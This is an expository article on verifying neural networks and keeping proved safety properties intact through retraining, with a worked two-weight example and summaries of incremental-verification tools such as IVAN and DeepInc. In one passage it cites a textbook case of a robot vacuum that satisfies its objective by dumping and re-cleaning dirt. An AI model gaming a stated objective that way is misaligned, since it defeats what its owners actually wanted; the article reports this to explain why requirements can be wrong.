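# Retraining and reusing learned software without losing verified properties

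## What a verified property is, and how retraining can break it

A trainable system is software whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training can change. The most common kind is the neural network, which consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and it can run again years later on new examples. A developer can train a network that recognises some objects to recognise others, or tune a driving system on unusual scenes encountered on the road, without writing a new program.

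Some of these systems steer vehicles, warn pilots or support diagnoses. The people responsible for them want to know that certain outputs can never occur, which a good average score cannot show. Researchers can prove this for some small and medium-sized networks, but each proof applies to one set of weights, and adaptation produces another. Adaptation here means any change to the weights after someone has proved or tested something about the system. Its common forms are fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, and continual learning, which is training on a series of tasks, usually without the data from earlier ones.

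### Properties and proofs

A property is a precise requirement on behaviour, claimed for a set of inputs called the input range. Cheng and Yan (2020) write this formally in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*: for all x in D_in, f(x) lies in D_out, where f is the network, D_in is the input range and D_out is the set of outputs considered safe.

ACAS Xu, a much-studied example, is a family of 45 small networks that engineers developed as a prototype for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder and produces one of five advisories, from "no conflict" to a strong turn. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) uses a form of property 3 that confines each input to an interval (the first must lie between −0.3035 and −0.2986) and requires that the network never outputs "no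 conflict" for those inputs. Robustness has the same form, with a small neighbourhood around one image as the input range and a requirement that the label stay the same throughout it. So does individual fairness, which requires the same label for any two people who differ only in an attribute such as gender.

Verification means proving mathematically that a system has a property. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes how tools usually do this. They search for an input that violates the property, and the property holds if no such input can exist. The search ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample,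 earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The rules define a problem instance as a property, a network and a time limit, so retraining the network creates a new instance with no answer yet.

Some tools also store a certificate, which is evidence that a system has a given property, in a form that someone else can recheck. For example, Pham and Sun's certificates list a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network.

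### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two units and two trainable weights:

y = a·ReLU(x) − b·ReLU(x − 0.5), with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the most common fixed function in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Let x be a sensor reading between 0 and 1 and y a motor command. The property is y ≤ 1, because the motor can't tolerate a command above 1.

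The way to attempt a proof that takes the least computation is with interval bounds, which replace every quantity with the lowest and highest values it could take. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so 1.2·ReLU(x) is at most 1.2. The network subtracts 0.8·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is at least 0, so y ≤ 1.2. This bound is true, but it neither proves the property nor produces a counterexample. It is loose because it uses x = 1 in the first term and some x below 0.5 in the second, although x must have the same value in both.

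Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases until each case has a proof or a counterexample appears. The natural place to split is x = 0.5, where ReLU(x − 0.5) becomes positive. Up to that point, the network is y = 1.2x, with a maximum of 0.6. Above it, y = 1.2x − 0.8(x − 0.5) = 0.4x + 0.4, with a maximum of 0.8 at x = 1. Both maxima are under 1 and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

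The split works because each half leaves a single straight line to check. Interval bounds on the upper half alone would still give 1.2. Splitting that half again at x = 0.75 would lower the bounds to 0.9 and 1.0, which is just low enough.

Rounding matters when a bound lands exactly on the limit. Complete verification tools, which in principle always reach a definite answer, mostly calculate with exact real numbers, whereas the running network rounds its results. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that such proofs may therefore differ from what the machine computes. The competition had a similar problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions let a counterexample miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers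 required counterexample inputs to meet the specification exactly. A tool is now not penalised if the output satisfies its condition only to within 0.0001, but such a counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

The larger difficulty is the number of cases. The example has one switch that matters, but an ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units, which gives 300 switches and up to 2^300 combinations. Real tools avoid checking most of them, but Urban and Miné report that Reluplex, an early verifier, took several hours on these networks and more than two days in one case. Its successor, Marabou, finished every ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses graphics processors to compute much tighter bounds than the simple intervals above and combines them with branch and bound. Even so, Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification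 "remains an open problem". Dolcetti and colleagues put the competition's networks at a few hundred to a few million weights, compared with hundreds of billions for large language models.

### What tests and samples can support

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. Four tests of the example, at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, give 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. All four pass, but they don't prove anything about the output at x = 0.9.

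Testing can also support a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on a failure rate or an average that holds with stated confidence, given samples from a stated distribution. Suppose 300 independent samples all pass. A system that failed on 1% of inputs would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time, so one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This may be the strongest guarantee available for systems too large to verify. However, it permits some failures, and it is only as reliable as the match between the sampled distribution and the inputs in use. Urban and Miné criticize trained models in general because their guarantees are probabilistic and tied to the training data, which falls short of the standard required of traditional safety-critical software.

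Some proofs rely partly on statistics. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) want to prove that a network keeps its average performance on an old task. They have only a finite sample from the task's distribution, so they add a bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true one. The result therefore holds with high probability, not certainty.

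### How a result lapses

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem about an agent design: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." In the example, φ is "x lies between 0 and 1" and ψ is "y ≤ 1". For a trainable system, the theorem should also include the weights, so it becomes "if a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, and x lies between 0 and 1, then y ≤ 1". The weights, the assumptions and the requirements can each change.

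**The weights change.** This is adaptation, the main subject of the rest of this section. Dolcetti and colleagues call verification a one-time step that needs no repetition "unless the model changes". That is a large exception for a system that people bought because it can be retrained.

**The inputs or surroundings change.** If the example gets a new sensor that reads up to 2, the unchanged network outputs 0.4·2 + 0.4 = 1.2. Cheng and Yan ran into this problem with a one-tenth-scale model car that steered by camera. They had set the input range by recording the lowest and highest values that reached the part of the network being verified, then adding a margin. On the track, some images produced values outside that range, so the earlier proof did not cover them. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) also treats changed inputs and changed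 weights as separate reasons to verify again.

**The requirement changes.** If a weaker motor lowers the limit to 0.7, the network breaks it at x = 1, where it outputs 0.8. Sometimes the requirement was wrong from the start. Russell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can satisfy that to the letter by dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt again, but the owner wanted a clean floor. Cheng and Yan leave open how to reuse proofs when the specification changes.

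The old theorem remains true in all of these cases, but it no longer applies to the system in use, and the software may not warn of this.

Russell and colleagues list false assumptions and wrong requirements as the ways a verified agent can still fail to be beneficial. They treat learning separately, as something that makes verification itself harder. Designers use learning because they do not know enough about the environment in advance, and the same ignorance makes it hard to state φ. Learning theory offers statistical guarantees, but mostly for simple settings with independent samples, and even there Russell and colleagues consider the necessary sample sizes prohibitive. One partial remedy they mention is the partial program, in which the designer fixes certain constraints on behaviour in ordinary code and leaves the rest to learning. They also discuss systems that modify themselves many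 times, where a sufficiently powerful formal system runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem if it is used in the obvious way to show that a similar system can be trusted. A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, concedes that for large and complex systems good engineering standards may give more confidence than formal proof.

### Retraining the example

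Suppose the operator wants a stronger response at low readings. The new training data contain only inputs with x ≤ 0.5, and the target output is 1.6x.

On these inputs ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero, so the network's output is a·x. Training minimises the average of (a·x − 1.6x)², which reaches zero at a = 1.6. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The other weight, b, doesn't change because it has no effect on the output at any training point. Retraining therefore ends with a = 1.6 and b = 0.8. The retrained network fits the new data perfectly, and its largest output on those data is 0.8, well within the limit.

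At x = 1, however, the output is now 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. The network exceeds the limit for every x above 0.75, which is a quarter of the input range. The property failed as soon as a passed 1.4, halfway through the retraining, and the training loss kept falling smoothly through that point.

The loss could not have reflected the failure, because it averages over training points, none of which lies above 0.5, and has no term for the property. Adding a penalty for outputs above 1 on the training data would change nothing, since all of those outputs respect the limit. The four old tests still pass, with outputs of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. Testing any number of samples from the new data would also find no failures, so a statistical guarantee based on them would miss the problem. Ten samples drawn uniformly at random from the whole input range would miss it only about 6% of the time, but someone would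 have to remember what that range was.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The weight a affects the output on both halves of the input range, so retraining on data from one half changed the behaviour on the other. In larger networks, the same kind of interference can ruin whole skills. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when training on new data severely damages what a network learned before. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the literature back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and cites cases from image classification, game-playing agents and language models.

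Pham and Sun measured how retraining affects verified properties. They trained one network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and proved it robust around 25 test images. They then added units and retrained it on the digits 5 to 9 by ordinary continual learning, without the old data. They did the same with a network for small colour photographs, again with 25 properties. None of the 50 properties still held after retraining. Of 42 ACAS Xu networks that had property 3, five lost it after retraining. A network that predicts income from census data kept all ten of its fairness properties.

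Pham and Sun conjecture that the loss depends mainly on how far the new data lie from the old. These results fit that conjecture, though they cover only four datasets. The census network may also have been an easier case, since its new data came from a tool for finding unfair decisions. Their verifier uses approximations, so some of the 50 properties counted as lost may still have held after retraining, even though the tool could no longer prove them. The distinction matters little to someone who has to sign off the system, because either way they no longer have a proof.

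But a model can forget some of its earlier behavior without losing a property, because the property constrains it much less than a requirement to behave as before would. If retraining in the example had stopped at a = 1.4, the outputs on the upper half would have shifted by as much as 0.2, and y ≤ 1 would still have held.

Palit and colleagues trained a language model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people only. In one setting, its recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and later declined permanently. They attribute the collapse to early updates that pushed the internal representations of all facts in a common direction, which hid the old facts without erasing them. This suggests that a lost skill may be recoverable, but recovery is less help with a property that must hold whenever the system runs,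 because the system can violate it during the collapse. Language models also show a related loss in their safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, which developers train and test but do not prove.

### Whether adaptation and guarantee must conflict

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the tension between adaptation and assurance "a central obstacle" to deploying learning systems safely. They argue that regular updates are necessary because inputs drift and people discover new vulnerabilities. Yet validating everything again after each update is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long, or needs data that is no longer available. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues observe that existing complete verifiers had to start from scratch after even a slight change to the network, and that developers therefore still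 judge networks mainly by accuracy on a test set.

Never updating a learned system preserves its guarantee only if its inputs stay the same, and it removes the reason for using a trainable system.

In the example, the new task and the old property can both be satisfied without losing accuracy on the new data. With a = 1.6 and b = 1.2, the output below x = 0.5 is 1.6x, exactly as the new task requires. Above x = 0.5, the output is 0.4x + 0.6, which reaches a maximum of 1.0 at x = 1, so the old property still holds. Ordinary training missed this solution because the new data fit equally well with b = 0.8 and b = 1.2, and nothing pushed b from one to the other.

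This also shows the limits of a popular defence against forgetting, which is to penalise changes to the old weights. Here such a penalty would limit the change in a, which would hurt performance on the new task, and leave b unchanged, even though b must change for the property to hold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues grant that this method and its relatives, such as replaying old data or freezing some of the weights, often reduce forgetting, but object that none of them certifies the result.

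Some new tasks cannot be fully learned without violating the requirement. If the new target were 2.5x, the correct output at x = 0.5 would be 1.25, and no choice of weights could produce that output and stay within the limit. The operator would have to give up part of the task or part of the requirement. In many other cases, weights that satisfy both exist, but it is difficult to find them and show that they satisfy both. Four families of methods address this problem.

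- Check the retrained network again, and reuse as much of the old proof as possible to keep this cheap.
- Compute a safe weight region, a set of weights all proved to satisfy the property, and keep retraining inside it, an approach with a forerunner in Diana Gordon's work on adaptive agents.
- Let the weights change freely and put a guard outside the trained part, a fixed component that corrects or replaces any output that would break the property; for the example, one that passes on y or 1, whichever is smaller.
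- Prove something about the training procedure itself, so that whatever weights it returns have the property, either always or with a stated probability.

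## Checking the changed network again by reusing the old proof

The most direct way to handle retraining is to verify the new network too. Starting from scratch after every update takes a lot of computation, but many updates leave most of a network's behaviour unchanged, so the cases used in the old proof may nearly be enough for the new one. Incremental verification saves some of the old work and reuses it to shorten the new check.

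Developers of ordinary software have reused old proofs to check changed programs at industrial scale for years. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* explains why this is harder for networks. A typical program edit changes a small part of the code, whereas a network update changes weights in many layers at once and so can affect almost every part of the old proof.

### What a finished proof leaves behind

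A branch-and-bound proof is a tree. The root represents the whole problem, with every input in the range and every unit free to be on or off. (A ReLU unit is on when the number going into it is zero or more, and off otherwise.) If the bounds at a node are too loose, the verifier picks a unit and creates two children, one with that unit on and one with it off. A node that the bounds settle becomes a leaf, and the proof is finished when every branch ends in such a leaf.

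The tree for the example network has three nodes. At the root, interval bounds gave y ≤ 1.2, which was inconclusive. The two leaves are "second unit off", where y is at most 0.6, and "second unit on", where y is at most 0.8.

A verifier can save the list of cases, the bounds it computed for each case, and the conflicts it learned (combinations of on and off settings that cannot contain a violation). Only the list of cases is safe to reuse after an update. The cases "on" and "off" cover every input whatever the values of a and b, but the bounds 0.6 and 0.8, and any conflicts that follow from them, depend on the old weights.

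*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* states a lemma that, for any tree of this kind, the property holds if and only if it holds at every leaf. The lemma applies regardless of which network produced the tree, so a verifier can start from the old leaves, recompute the bounds with the new weights, and split further wherever the bounds no longer suffice. Starting from an unsuitable tree makes verification slower, but it can't lead to a false proof.

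### Rechecking the example

Suppose retraining moves a from 1.2 to 1.3 and leaves b at 0.8. When the second unit is off, y = 1.3x, which has a maximum of 0.65 at x = 0.5. When it is on, y = 0.5x + 0.4, which has a maximum of 0.9 at x = 1. Both maximums are under 1, so the old proof still works with these two new values.

With a = 1.6, the maximum in the first case is 0.8. In the second case y = 0.8x + 0.4, which reaches 1.2 at x = 1, so x = 1 is a counterexample, and the verifier finds it with the same two calculations. The better solution from the previous section, a = 1.6 and b = 1.2, gives maxima of 0.8 and 1.0, so the old list of cases also verifies that network, even though both weights have changed a lot.

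Starting from the leaves saved one of the three calculations, the one at the root. If every split makes two children, a tree has one more leaf than internal nodes, so even in a large tree, skipping the internal nodes removes just under half of the work. To save more, the verifier needs a better tree than the old one.

How the tree describes its cases also matters. Suppose an update leaves a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 but moves the second unit's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If the tree splits on whether the second unit is on or off, the output is still a straight line in each case, with maxima of 0.72 and 0.88. If it splits on whether x is below or above 0.5, the output now bends inside the upper case, and a verifier that relies on straight lines must split that case again. Splitting by input works with any kind of unit and suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. But it scales badly to images with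 thousands of pixels, so tools for image classifiers mostly split by unit.

### How IVAN improves the old tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* introduces IVAN, a tool that revises the old tree before using it. It does this on the assumption that splits which helped with the old network will help with the new one, and that splits which did little can be removed.

IVAN starts by scoring the old splits. For each node, the verifier has a lower bound on the safety margin, which is 1 − y in the example, and a leaf closes when this bound is zero or more. A split's score is the smaller of its two children's improvements in the bound over the parent node. In the example, the bound is −0.2 at the root, 0.4 with the second unit off and 0.2 with it on. The improvements are 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is 0.4.

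IVAN removes any split that scored below a threshold θ. The parent node then takes over the later splits of the child whose bound moved less, since that child's problem is closer to the parent's. IVAN throws away the other child's subtree.

The verifier then computes bounds for the leaves of this smaller tree, using the new weights. Some may not close, and it has to choose further units to split. Verifiers normally rank the candidates by an estimate H of how much each split will help. IVAN averages the scores that each unit earned across the old tree, calls the average H_obs, and ranks the units by

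α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the usual estimate still counts.

The paper demonstrates this on a network with two inputs and four ReLU units, whose proof tree has nine nodes. Verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations, or five with the new ranking. Starting from the old tree's five leaves also takes five. IVAN starts from the pruned tree's three leaves, all of which close, so it needs three.

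### Speed-ups by type of change

IVAN's developers tested it on ACAS Xu and on five image classifiers. For the classifiers, the property was robustness around individual images. Some updates quantized the network, storing each weight with fewer bits to make the network faster, and others changed every weight at random. The table gives the speed relative to verifying from scratch, so a value below 1 means reuse made the check slower.

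| Network | Units | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% random change | 5% random change | 10% random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
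| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The gains shrink as the weights change more. At 10%, four of the five classifiers would have been quicker to verify from scratch, and the largest had reached that point by 5%. The developers attribute this to the old tree no longer resembling the one needed for the new network, so the verifier starts with poor splits and has to work around them.

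Most of the time saved comes from a few hard properties. On the 16-bit version of the smallest classifier, IVAN checked one property 43 times faster than a check from scratch (1.73 seconds instead of 75.54) because pruning had cut the property's tree from 345 nodes to 28. IVAN made little difference for 83 other properties, but those took only 16.27 seconds altogether.

Pruning and reordering account for much of this. Without them, starting from the old leaves gave speeds between 0.75 and 2.51 times the baseline on the quantized classifiers. (The ceiling of two assumes that both runs end with the same tree and that every calculation takes equally long, which real runs don't guarantee.)

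A bigger reservation is that none of these changes is retraining. Unlike rounding and random noise, retraining moves weights in whatever direction fits the new data. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* gives fine-tuning as one of its motivations, but its experiments include no fine-tuned network. It argues that 2% noise on every weight already disturbs a network more than fine-tuning usually does, though in the example ordinary retraining raised a by a third. The experiments also compare each changed network with a single original, so they do not show how useful a tree remains over a long series of updates.

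### Reusing the reason why a case closed

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, a tool that saves the reason each case closed as well as the list of cases. DeepInc extends the Marabou verifier, which treats verification as constraint solving. Marabou writes the network, the input range and the opposite of the property as equations and inequalities, then looks for numbers that satisfy all of them, which would be a counterexample.

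Here, a case closes when an equation contradicts the bounds on its own variables. In the example's second case, a violation needs y > 1, but y = 0.4x + 0.4 and x ≤ 1 limit y to at most 0.8. After an update, DeepInc computes tighter bounds for the new weights and tests whether the same equation still gives a contradiction. With a = 1.3, y can be at most 0.9, so the case closes again immediately. With a = 1.6, y can reach 1.2, so the contradiction disappears and DeepInc returns to an ordinary search within that case. Yang and colleagues found that tighter bounds were usually enough without rebuilding the old set of equations, and they used this shortcut in their experiments.

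If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc changes the order of its search. It starts with the case that contained the counterexample, then searches the cases that the earlier search never reached, nearest first, and finally the cases that had closed.

Yang and colleagues ran DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 units, after random weight changes of up to 5%. It beat plain Marabou in 81% of the runs and took about half as long in total. Between 86% and 89% of the cases closed in the old proof closed again without a new search, and this share barely depended on the size of the change.

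However, DeepInc was only 61% faster where the property held, compared with 4,101% faster where there was a counterexample. (The paper's abstract attributes the largest gains to properties that hold, which contradicts its results section.) The gain seems to be larger with a counterexample because the tool can use the old one to choose where to look. The new counterexample lay in the same case as the old one in more than 90% of the runs where DeepInc found it faster than Marabou, and in none of the runs where DeepInc was slower.

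In every run, the changed network had the same verdict as the original. That's encouraging for small random changes, but it also means the experiments never tested an update that broke a property.

### Bounding how far the outputs have moved

One can keep the old proof's conclusion and bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, rather than repeat the proof. If the old output never exceeds 0.8 and the new output is never more than 0.1 higher, the new output never exceeds 0.9. ReluDiff, which Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang published in 2020, computes such a bound over a whole input range, splitting the range where necessary. The same group soon followed it with NeuroDiff, which scales better.

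The bound must be on the difference between the two networks' outputs for the same input. With a = 1.3, subtracting the formulas gives a difference of 0.1·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.1, small enough to prove the property. Comparing output ranges isn't enough, because the old outputs lie between 0 and 0.8 and the new ones between 0 and 0.9, which only shows that the difference lies between −0.8 and 0.9.

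When a = 1.6, the difference is 0.4·ReLU(x), which is at most 0.4. The total is then 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is too high to prove the property. If b = 1.2 as well, the difference is 0.4x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.2 after that. The total is then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, which is just low enough.

A single difference bound can show that every property over that input range still holds if its old margin was large enough, whereas IVAN needs a separate tree for each property. However, the calculation can overestimate the output because it adds two worst cases that may occur at different inputs. If an update raised the example's output by 0.3 near x = 0.2 and nowhere else, the sum would be 1.1, but the actual output at x = 0.2 would be only 0.54. Retraining for a new task is supposed to change outputs, so large but harmless differences are likely to be common.

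When only the last layer changes, a short calculation can replace the check altogether. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* proves that the old tree still works if

δ ≤ m / (‖C‖·η)

Here δ is the size of the update (the square root of the summed squares of the weight changes), and m is the smallest safety margin the old proof established. The vector that defines the property has length ‖C‖, which is 1 in the example, and η is the maximum possible length of the vector entering the last layer.

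Both weights in the example belong to the last layer, so the same reasoning applies. The margin m is 0.2. The vector entering the last layer is (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.5)), which is longest at x = 1, where it equals (1, 0.5) and has length 1.118. So any update of size up to 0.2/1.118 ≈ 0.179 keeps the property. Moving a to 1.3 is an update of size 0.1, so it needs no recheck. The formula is slightly conservative, because with b fixed the property holds until a = 1.4. It also excludes a = 1.6 and b = 1.2, an update of size 0.57, which the old tree still proves. But the formula gives a whole set of safe weights before any training, and the methods in the next section build on that idea.

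Wei and Liu's 2021 paper on online verification, mentioned in the previous section, also concentrates on the last layer. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes their work as covering relatively small networks and using incomplete verification, which can fail to prove a true property. Last-layer changes are a natural place to start because developers often adapt a network by retraining only that layer.

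### Proofs shared between queries

Some methods with similar names reuse work across different queries about a network whose weights stay fixed. For example, to prove that no change to three pixels can alter an image's label, a verifier may have to answer tens of thousands of closely related queries. These methods help after the network is updated only if the verifier can first re-establish that what it reuses holds for the new weights.

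Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues introduced shared certificates in 2022. The method stores a template, which is a set of values at some layer of the network, together with a proof that all of them lead to an acceptable output. When a later query reaches that layer, the verifier tests whether the query's values fit inside the template, and if they do, it can stop there. According to Das and colleagues, this cut the computation needed for verification by a factor of up to 2.9.

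In the example with a = 1.2, let h be the output of the first unit. Whenever h ≤ 0.8, y is at most 0.96, whatever the second unit outputs. The condition h ≤ 0.8 is a template, and it settles any query about inputs between 0.2 and 0.7, because h is at most 0.7 for those inputs. If a rises to 1.3, the same condition allows y to reach 1.04, so the template no longer proves the property. It has to shrink, for example to h ≤ 0.75, which keeps y at or below 0.975.

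Ugare, Singh and Misailovic developed proof transfer for this situation, also in 2022. Their method transforms the original network's templates to fit approximate versions of the network, such as quantized ones, and then uses the transformed templates for many queries. It covers a few kinds of robustness, such as robustness to changes in a small patch of an image, and works with incomplete verifiers, whereas IVAN is complete and handles more general properties.

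**When templates stop helping.** Das and colleagues examined how far template reuse can go. They model the speed-up as

1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer that holds the template, ρ is the share of queries that fit it, and c is the cost of building and comparing templates, as a fraction of the ordinary cost. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 and 80% of queries fitting, the saving is 0.8 × 5/7, or 57%, which makes verification 2.3 times as fast before the cost c. If no queries fit, only c remains and the check gets slower.

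Whether queries fit in a template depends largely on which units are stable. A unit is stable for a query if its bounds show that it is always on or always off. A unit that is unstable for a query is also unstable for any template that contains the query. If different queries have different unstable units, a template wide enough for all of them has so many unstable units that the verifier probably can't prove anything about it. Das and colleagues therefore measure jointly stable neurons, the share of units in a layer that are stable for at least a given fraction of the queries.

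They measured this on networks of 1,400 units, trained in six different ways on digits or small photographs. Few queries matched at the first layer. More matched at later layers, where stopping early saves less. Networks trained for certified robustness generally had higher match rates. Joint stability explained most of the pattern, but some networks trained on photographs had high stability and almost no matches.

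Das and colleagues then ran 750,000 queries per network on networks of 1,400 to 8,448 units. An existing policy that always places one template at each of two fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast where many queries matched a template, but slowed it by 1% to 14% where few did. Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 queries per image to choose the layers and the number of templates, and uses no templates if they seem unlikely to save time. On a digit network trained to resist attacks, templates matched 0.5% of queries at the fixed layers and 88.7% with FastCert's choices. Over 48 configurations, FastCert averaged 1.13 times the speed of the fixed policy and was slower in only one.

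They conclude that some combinations of network, training method and data are fundamentally unsuited to this kind of reuse. All of these queries concerned unchanged networks, so the results don't show how well templates hold after an update. If anything, an update makes reuse harder, because each template also has to be valid for the new weights.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neuron settings that a verifier has ruled out. They show that a conflict remains valid if the new query concerns the same network and covers the same or fewer inputs and bad outputs, because any input that violated the new query would also have violated the old one. This suits tasks such as finding the largest safe neighbourhood around an image, where each query narrows the one before. The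 verifier passes the old conflicts to a separate logic solver, which rules out branches before any new search. The researchers built this into Marabou and report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

A conflict can be reused safely only if the network stays the same. The proof for a = 1.2 rules out any violation with the second unit on. If a verifier kept that conflict after retraining to a = 1.6, it would skip the branch that contains x = 1 and report a false property as proved. IVAN avoids this by keeping only the cases and recomputing every bound.

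### How large the networks can be

All of these results come from small networks. The largest in the IVAN experiments had 9,508 units, and the verifier often ran out of time even on that one. On the network's 8-bit version, verification from scratch left 17 of 96 robustness properties unresolved, and IVAN left 13. One of the shapes Das and colleagues used was a fully connected network with nine layers of 500 units. With small colour photographs as inputs, a network of this shape has about 3.5 million weights, which is about the size of the largest networks in the annual verification competition.

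How large a network these tools can check depends on the property and the training method. In one set of runs, Das and colleagues proved 85.3% of the queries for an 8,448-unit photograph classifier trained to resist changes to image patches, but only 54.3% for a smaller one with ordinary training. The queries concerned changes to a few pixels of one image, which is far narrower than a requirement on every possible image. None of these tools comes close to handling large language models.

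Reuse doesn't change these limits much. In the worst case, each additional undecided unit doubles the number of cases. IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster on image classifiers, which in that worst case offsets a little more than one extra unit. Reuse is practical for networks that someone can already verify in hours and wants to update every week.

### When the recheck fails

A faster check does not affect whether the property survives. With a = 1.6, the operator learns after two calculations that the retrained network is unsafe, but still has no network that does the new task safely. In Pham and Sun's experiments, reusing the old proofs would at best have shown sooner that the robustness properties could no longer be proved. IVAN could not have reused those proofs directly, because Pham and Sun added units during retraining and IVAN's trees only work if the set of units is unchanged.

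The operator can keep the old network, or retrain with the counterexample added to the data and check again. This loop may never end, although faster checks make it more practical. Yang and colleagues tried a version of it on five ACAS Xu networks that violated a property. They retrained each network to repair the violation, capped how far any weight could move, and checked the result with DeepInc. The repair often failed when the cap was very tight, but with looser caps their method preserved more of the other properties, especially robustness, than existing repair methods did. The cap only made it likely that those properties would survive, so each one still had to be proved separately afterwards.

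## Limiting retraining to weights that are proved safe

An operator who rechecks the property after retraining may have to discard the new weights, wasting the training. The operator can instead prove beforehand which weight changes cannot break the property, and let training make only those. Nobody then has to verify the retrained system, but it can learn only what the permitted changes allow.

### Learning steps proved safe in advance

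Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, built on an idea she first published in 1998 to develop this approach for software agents whose plans are finite-state automata. Her running example is a planetary mission with two rovers and a lander. A finite-state automaton is a fixed set of states joined by arrows that each have a condition. At every time step, each agent takes an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and follows the arrow whose condition matches. A plan therefore defines a set of permitted action sequences, and it has a property if every sequence satisfies that property.

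Gordon considers two classes of property. An invariance property rules something out at all times, such as a rover delivering samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response property requires a response to eventually follow a trigger. For example, if the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. The agents learn by applying what Gordon calls learning operators, which are small edits to their plans. An operator can delete or add an arrow, narrow or widen an arrow's condition, or move a condition from one arrow to another.

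Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. The new plan permits only sequences that the old one permitted, and all of those satisfied the property. Deletion is therefore safe for both invariance and response properties, and so is narrowing a condition. Deleting an arrow on the path between a trigger and its response is also safe, because it removes the whole sequence, including the trigger. The learner must still check that some sequences remain, because a plan that permits none satisfies every property but is useless.

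Adding an arrow is unsafe. If the new arrow lets the rover deliver while the lander transmits, the invariance property fails immediately.

An operator called "stay" is safe for some properties but not others. It moves a condition from an arrow that leaves a state to an arrow that loops back to the same state. This makes no new action reachable, so it can't break an invariance property. But it can break a property that requires every action a to lead eventually to an action d. Suppose a moves the agent from state 2 to state 3 on the way to d. After the edit, a leaves the agent in state 2, where it can repeat a forever without reaching d.

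For operators without an advance proof, Gordon's algorithms recheck the plan starting from the states that learning altered. In the best case in her experiments, one algorithm was half a billion times faster than full verification. Fewer of the advance proofs hold when several agents learn separately. A "stay" edit to one agent's plan can make a new combination of states reachable in the joint plan, so these edits are no longer guaranteed to preserve invariance properties, although deletions remain safe.

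The operators that are safe for both classes of property only remove options. Giving an agent a new action requires one of the other operators, followed by a recheck.

### A safe region for the example network

In the example network, lowering a or raising b is also always safe, because either change can only lower the output and so cannot break y ≤ 1. Such changes are rare in larger networks, where changing one weight usually raises some outputs and lowers others. Even in the example, the new task needs a higher a, which is the unsafe direction.

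The output consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5, so its maximum is at x = 0, 0.5 or 1, where the output equals 0, 0.5a and a − 0.5b respectively. The property therefore holds exactly when a ≤ 2 and b ≥ 2a − 2.

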